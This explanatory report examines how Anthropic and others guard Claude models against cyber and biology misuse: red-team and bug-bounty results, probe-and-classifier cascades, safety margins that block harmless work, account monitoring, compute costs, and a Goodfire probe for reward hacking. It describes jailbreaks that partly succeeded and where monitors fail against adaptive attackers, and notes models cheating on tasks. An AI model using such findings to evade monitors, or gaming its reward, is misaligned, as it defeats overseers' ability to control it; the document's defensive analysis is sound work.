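When nobody was trying to evade it, the system flagged 407 of 410 runs of a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit flaws in browser software. It flagged them after an average of 27 turns.

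For most of the adversarial tests, Anthropic set realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or developing ransomware. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions within hours, then sometimes several steps of a longer attack, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
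| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, and about five on another technique | One exploit for the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks |

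None of these testers found a universal jailbreak, which for these tests meant one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of their tasks. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware.

The 1,000 hours of the public bounty are limited evidence that the probe withstands adaptive attackers, because participants had no access to the API that highly automated attacks require and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They also attacked a different model, whose probe was trained on the same data but on that model's activations. Anthropic acknowledges all these limits.

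The private bounty used Fable 5 itself but was too small to add much evidence. At the public bounty's rate of two successes in 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average. Even if Fable 5 were ten times as easy to break, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no successes.

Anthropic's automated red-teamer was an agent built on a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful. Unlike the bounty participants, it could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their standard safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the bounty results because the same attacker faced each system, though the systems differed in their models as well as their safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and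 had legitimate uses.

AISI's results are the most troubling, but they are interim. AISI had little time, was still adapting its methods to long tasks, and warned against using the hours its attacks took to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models. Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's target of several days depends on what counts as a successful attack. AISI got single answers within hours and parts of longer attacks after about two more days, but it had not reliably obtained complete attacks by the time the model was released.

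Anthropic does not report whether the probe or the text classifier missed the successful attacks, so the results don't show which of the two needs strengthening.

#### A second round in September

Claude Fable 5.1 has the same two-stage design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports that the model's classifiers reached the top of the scale on a fixed set of harmful examples, so the test can't measure further progress. Against an updated automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

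Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. Four sessions produced a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well without Fable's help. It found no evidence of a jailbreak that would get the highest rating on its severity scale.

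### The safety margin

Anthropic can't train a detector on jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, so it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A harmful request then gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. Some jailbreaks unblock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon case was one of these.

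An invented example shows the benefit and drawback of the margin. Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 5 for harmful ones. The last two columns show the effect of jailbreaks that lower every harmful request's score by 2 and by 5, respectively.

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Caught after a drop of 2 | Caught after a drop of 5 |
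|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 97.7% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.9% | 84% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 fully offsets the weaker jailbreak, but the detector then flags more than 100 times as many harmless requests. Lowering it does little against the stronger jailbreak, because the detector can no longer tell jailbreaks from harmless requests. The attacks by Bailey and colleagues were closer to the stronger jailbreak. A safety margin is therefore most useful when attackers have limited control over the score.

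Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In cybersecurity, they blocked a large share of requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

In biology, the margin initially covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% mainly helped people with questions about symptoms, test results, coursework and clinical tasks. Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. It published no results from adaptive attacks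 with the announcement, so it is unclear how the narrower margin affects robustness.

Anthropic promised that researchers it still blocked could get access through vetting. By November, biomedical organisations could apply to use Mythos, the same model as Fable but without its full biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A company can also reduce false alarms by changing its rules. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive security work than Fable 5, partly because Anthropic decided to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. The detector may also have improved, but fewer blocks don't prove it.

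### What defenders can do

#### Hiding the detector's scores

A service can keep the detector's score secret and reveal only whether it blocked the request, which gives an attacker much less information per attempt. In experiments by Bailey and colleagues, attackers with less access were less successful, but other conditions also differed, so the experiments don't measure the benefit of secrecy alone.

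Hiding the detector's verdict as well would reveal even less to attackers. But users whose questions were sent to a weaker model would then not know why the answers were poor. Anthropic's apps currently notify users of the switch. The probes on Mythos Preview avoided this problem by monitoring silently, but they didn't block anything.

#### Retraining on new attacks

Training a new classifier after an attack is reported is the best-tested response. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained one that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

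Retraining is much less certain to help against the next attack. Bailey and colleagues repeatedly retrained a detector on the attacks that had beaten it, and their attacker always found new ones, though that attacker had far more access than a customer has. An update may at least slow down attackers outside the company. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt a jailbreak for an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. Retraining can therefore keep a hosted model reasonably safe if the company finds and fixes jailbreaks faster than attackers can replace them.

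#### Combining different detectors

Constitutional Classifiers++ combines a probe with a text classifier. The pair did well on recorded attacks, but the bounty produced too little data to show whether adding the probe helps against attackers who adapt to the detector.

Pairing two activation-based detectors may be a poor choice, because some attacks on one such detector also fooled another. A text classifier at least uses different evidence, but in a cascade it helps only if the probe's score is high enough to pass the exchange on to the classifier. Running both detectors on every exchange would remove this weakness but require much more computation.

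#### Watching accounts over time

A person developing a jailbreak usually fails many times before succeeding. Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of harmless requests at random. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests gets 0.5 flags on average and has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting five or more. An attacker who fails 50 times gets 50 flags. Counting flags per user could therefore expose attackers even if most individual flags are wrong.

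In practice, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist or a security tester may trigger the detector every day, and a wide safety margin makes this worse. If the safeguards trigger in 5% of an ordinary user's sessions, 100 sessions will produce about five flags, a number that was very rare in the example. To distinguish these users from attackers, a company would have to review their requests or verify their identities.

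Anthropic says it uses offline monitoring and access controls alongside its classifiers. According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, customers must also accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable, which would give reviewers some history to examine. The published tests of Fable 5 measured whether attacks worked, not whether Anthropic would have noticed and suspended the account first. No one has published a measurement of how account monitoring affects adaptive attackers.

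## The cost of running each kind of detector

A company could run a text classifier on every exchange instead of relying on a probe to pick out the suspicious ones. The main reason not to is cost, because the classifier has to process the whole conversation again in its own layers. Computation is only part of the expense, and for some services the smaller part.

### Operations per token

Cunningham and colleagues compare the two kinds of detector by counting operations, the individual multiplications and additions that a computer performs. In their example, the guarded model is Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and the probe uses all its layers. They assume L = 46 layers and d = 4,096 numbers per activation. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the result to a total, so for each token it needs

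2 × L × d = 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations

A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule, the guarded model needs 54 billion, so the text classifier adds about 15% to the computation per token and the probe adds 0.0007%.

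The rule for estimating a language model's compute leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the conversation, so it underestimates the compute a text classifier needs for long documents. A linear probe uses the same amount of compute for every token. An exchange classifier can store its work on earlier tokens and process only the new ones, which takes much less compute than reprocessing the whole conversation each time it updates its score.

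In attention probes like those in the Gemini study, each new token changes the weighted average over all the tokens, but Kramár and colleagues point out that the service doesn't have to recompute the average from scratch. For each head, it can keep running totals of the weighted scores and of the weights, then add one term to each total when a token arrives. They estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they compared them with.

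### The arithmetic of a cascade

The cost of a cascade with two stages is

cost = C₁ + f × C₂

Here, C₁ is the cost of running the first detector on all traffic, C₂ is the cost of running the second on all traffic, and f is the share of traffic that the first passes on to the second. Setting C₂ to 1 gives the result as a fraction of the cost of running the second detector on all traffic.

In Anthropic's cascade of two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so escalating less traffic would save little. Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute, and a probe uses almost none. With C₁ near zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold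 reduction.

Their figures for all four systems are relative to the oldest:

| System | Computation added | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | – |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 1.5 times as much |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5.4 times less |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 8 times less |

The last system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, but only part of this reduction comes from the probe. A newer text classifier and more efficient software would have reduced the computation to a third without any cascade. Screening with a smaller text classifier reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8, and replacing that smaller classifier with a probe reduced it by another factor of 8.

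The table doesn't show how much the detectors add to the cost of running Claude. Anthropic's original system added 23%. If the later version in the first row added about as much, the final system adds roughly 0.8%. This estimate is uncertain because the models that the detectors guard also changed.

The saving also depends heavily on f, which a company can measure only on real traffic. On recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and a text classifier could beat the text classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost, which implies that about 1% of exchanges reached the second stage. On Claude's real traffic the share was 5.5%, for which the formula gives an 18-fold saving. OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage detects sensitive topics such as biology rather than jailbreaks. Such a filter also sends ordinary coursework to the second stage, so the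 cascade's cost depends on how many users ask about the topic.

#### Flash as the second stage

Anthropic's probe sends every exchange that scores above one threshold to the text classifier, whereas Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use two thresholds in their cascade. The probe alone classifies prompts with very low or very high scores, and a language model classifies only those in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

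By the formula, one fiftieth means Flash does about 2% of the work it would do if it judged every prompt. Kramár and colleagues also describe a setting that sends 8% of prompts to Flash, which would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone if those prompts were of average length. Both savings are large, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also plotted results for many thresholds directly on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade.

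Spending more sometimes made detection worse. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model raised the error, because the model's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro made the cascade worse at every cost level, even though the cost estimate excluded Pro's reasoning tokens.

### Retraining one layer

Of the detectors that reuse the guarded model's computation, a linear probe adds the least computation of its own. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with another method, which copies the model's final layer and retrains the copy as a classifier. The copy takes its input from the layer below, so it reuses all the model's computation up to that point. The original final layer stays unchanged and continues to produce replies.

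The guarded model was the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models from the family as text classifiers for comparison. They trained all the detectors to flag attempts to get information about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that had drawn harmful replies from a Claude model in an earlier red-teaming exercise. The researchers scored each detector on the share of harmful prompts it caught at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving equal weight to the ranges 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%.

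| Detector | Assumed cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.1%* | Worse than a text classifier costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 0.1%* | Between text classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe, after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the running average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | Slightly better than a text classifier costing 25% |

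The starred figures are illustrative because Anthropic does not disclose the sizes of its models. The 0.1% figure for a probe is probably far too high, since the operation count for Gemma came to 0.0007%. The figure for one retrained layer depends on how many layers the model has, so the comparison with 25% could be somewhat better or worse with the true numbers.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one. This suggests the large model had already computed most of what a detector needs before its final layer. Separate text classifiers that matched the single-layer detector on the test did better than it on data like its training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the single-layer detector generalised better because it was built on a larger model.

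The methods were also tested as the first stage of a cascade, followed by a classifier as large as the guarded model. The running-average probe and the retrained layer each cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. When compute was limited to less than 5% of what the large classifier uses, the probe was the best first stage.

#### Delay for the user

Operation counts also don't measure waiting time. A probe that uses the prompt's own tokens produces its score as soon as the model has processed the prompt. A detector that adds a question about harm, or runs a retrained layer on such a question, needs extra work from the large model before it gives a verdict. A small text classifier can process the prompt on separate hardware at the same time, so it need not delay the first word of the reply. Once the reply begins, though, the classifier can score each new token only after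 receiving it, while a probe produces its score as the model writes. In a cascade, only the escalated exchanges wait for a second verdict.

A large gap in the study is that nobody attacked these detectors directly. The recorded attacks came from people trying to beat other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse against adaptive attacks, partly because the probes are built into the model under attack.

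### Asking Claude to judge its own conversations

When a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reuses this cache after a reply ends to check for misuse without processing the conversation again. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused.

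The guarded model in effect acts as its own text classifier, without having to read the conversation twice. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the output at about ten tokens and the added computation at under 2% on real traffic. This percentage depends on how much text each turn contains. An instruction and assessment totaling 50 tokens would add 2% to a turn of 2,500 tokens but 25% to a turn of 200.

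On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't account for any harmful conversations that both missed.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also tested the method on four models of different sizes. At the same false positive rate, it caught about 16% of violations with the smallest model and 96% with the largest, so a company with a small model would gain little from it. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the catch rate on the missing category hardly fell. This result may justify some of the extra cost, because probes on open models often failed on harmful requests that differed from their training data, but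 the two kinds of experiment are too different to compare directly.

Self-assessment takes thousands of times more compute than a linear probe on the same model, and perhaps twice as much as Anthropic's whole cascade. But a single self-assessment covers many areas of harm, while the cascade covers only one. A company could get the same coverage by training a probe for each area, which would add almost no compute when the detector runs, but it would need labelled examples from every area.

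The method is much weaker at blocking attacks. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested it this way, the share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again. Anthropic instead uses it for monitoring after the fact, which gives the person sending the request no signal. Zhang, Xia and colleagues write that since the method came into use in June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

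### A seller's view of the price

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company calls using a second language model for this "slow and prohibitively expensive", and illustrates the scale with an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in making text monitors look expensive.

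The operation counts allow a rough check. At 2,000 tokens each, those transcripts contain about 960 billion tokens. Suppose one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a plausible rate for data-centre hardware. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters would then need about 5,300 hours of chip time, so about 220 chips could finish in a day. A large AI company could easily afford that. But some agents' transcripts run to millions of tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter model may be too weak to recognise subtle cheating. A judge 100 times as large, working on transcripts 100 times as long, would need 10,000 times as much computation, and the word "prohibitively" would be fair.

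By the same count, a probe would need 15 minutes of chip time for the shorter transcripts, but only if it ran while the model was producing them. Companies normally keep the text and discard the activations, so to apply a new probe to old transcripts, they would have to run the guarded model over all the text again. That would take more compute than running a small text classifier.

A cascade also saves much less when the target is reward hacking, which Goodfire found in 50% to 96% of the runs it examined, across three open models and three sets of tasks. If the first stage correctly sent all of those runs to the second, f would be at least 0.5, and the cascade would cost at least half as much as running the second stage on everything. Cascades save so much on chatbots because harmful requests there are rare. Where misbehaviour is common, a probe saves a lot of money only if its operators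 act on its output without running a second stage.

### Costs that operation counts leave out

#### Building a probe for every model

A company that uses another company's hosted model can't run a probe on it, but it can run a text classifier on any model's output and keep the same classifier when it changes supplier.

Even a company with access to a model's weights has to train a new probe for each model, because the probe's weights w fit only the activations of the model it was trained on. This takes little computation. At the speed assumed above, a single chip would need less than three hours to run 70,000 training prompts of 1,000 tokens each through a model with 27 billion parameters. The company can also reuse its labels, but it has to set the thresholds again and repeat the adversarial tests, because an attack that failed on the last model's probe may work on the new one. In Anthropic's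 last bounty programme, more than 1,700 hours of attacks tested the probe on only one model.

#### Storing activations

Training a detector takes more storage than running it, because developers usually save the activations and reuse them many times. In the Gemma example, one token's activations across all layers contain 188,416 numbers. At two bytes per number, they take up about 377 kilobytes, while the token's text takes up only a few bytes. Saving the activations for a 900,000-token prompt would take 339 gigabytes for all layers, or 7.4 gigabytes for one layer.

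Kramár and colleagues used activations from only one layer, but those from long prompts still did not fit in the memory of their accelerators, the specialised chips used for training. The training program had to keep moving data in and out, so training on long prompts took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. Linear and attention probes are so small that this might be tolerable for a single training run. But the researchers trained each design many times, and their automated search tried many more designs, so every one of those runs would have needed the extra resources.

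#### Engineering

Standard software for running language models produces text, so to use a probe on live traffic, engineers have to give it the model's activations at every token and connect its output to whatever stops the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* credits 14 of its 29 authors with work on the infrastructure for probes and classifiers. Text classifiers alone would have required some of that work, so the number doesn't show how much of the effort was due to the probe. A small company might reasonably decide that a ready-made text classifier is cheaper, even if it uses thousands of times as much computation.

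#### Reviewing false alarms

Having people review flagged conversations costs far more than running either kind of detector. On the hardware assumed above, a text classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 11 hours of chip time to screen a million harmless conversations of 2,000 tokens each. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag 10,000 of them, and reviewers who spent two minutes on each would need 333 hours. Lowering the rate to 0.9% would save 33 of those hours, three times the classifier's chip time. A service that relies on human review should therefore choose the more accurate detector, even when a probe would cost almost nothing to run.

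According to 凤凰网, Anthropic reduces this work by grouping the flags from self-assessment by organisation each night and passing on the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day, instead of reviewing each flag separately. In one case, this led reviewers to a single customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

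A service that automatically refuses or redirects flagged requests needs few reviewers, but users lose time and get worse answers when it mistakenly flags their requests, as happened to biologists when Fable 5 launched.
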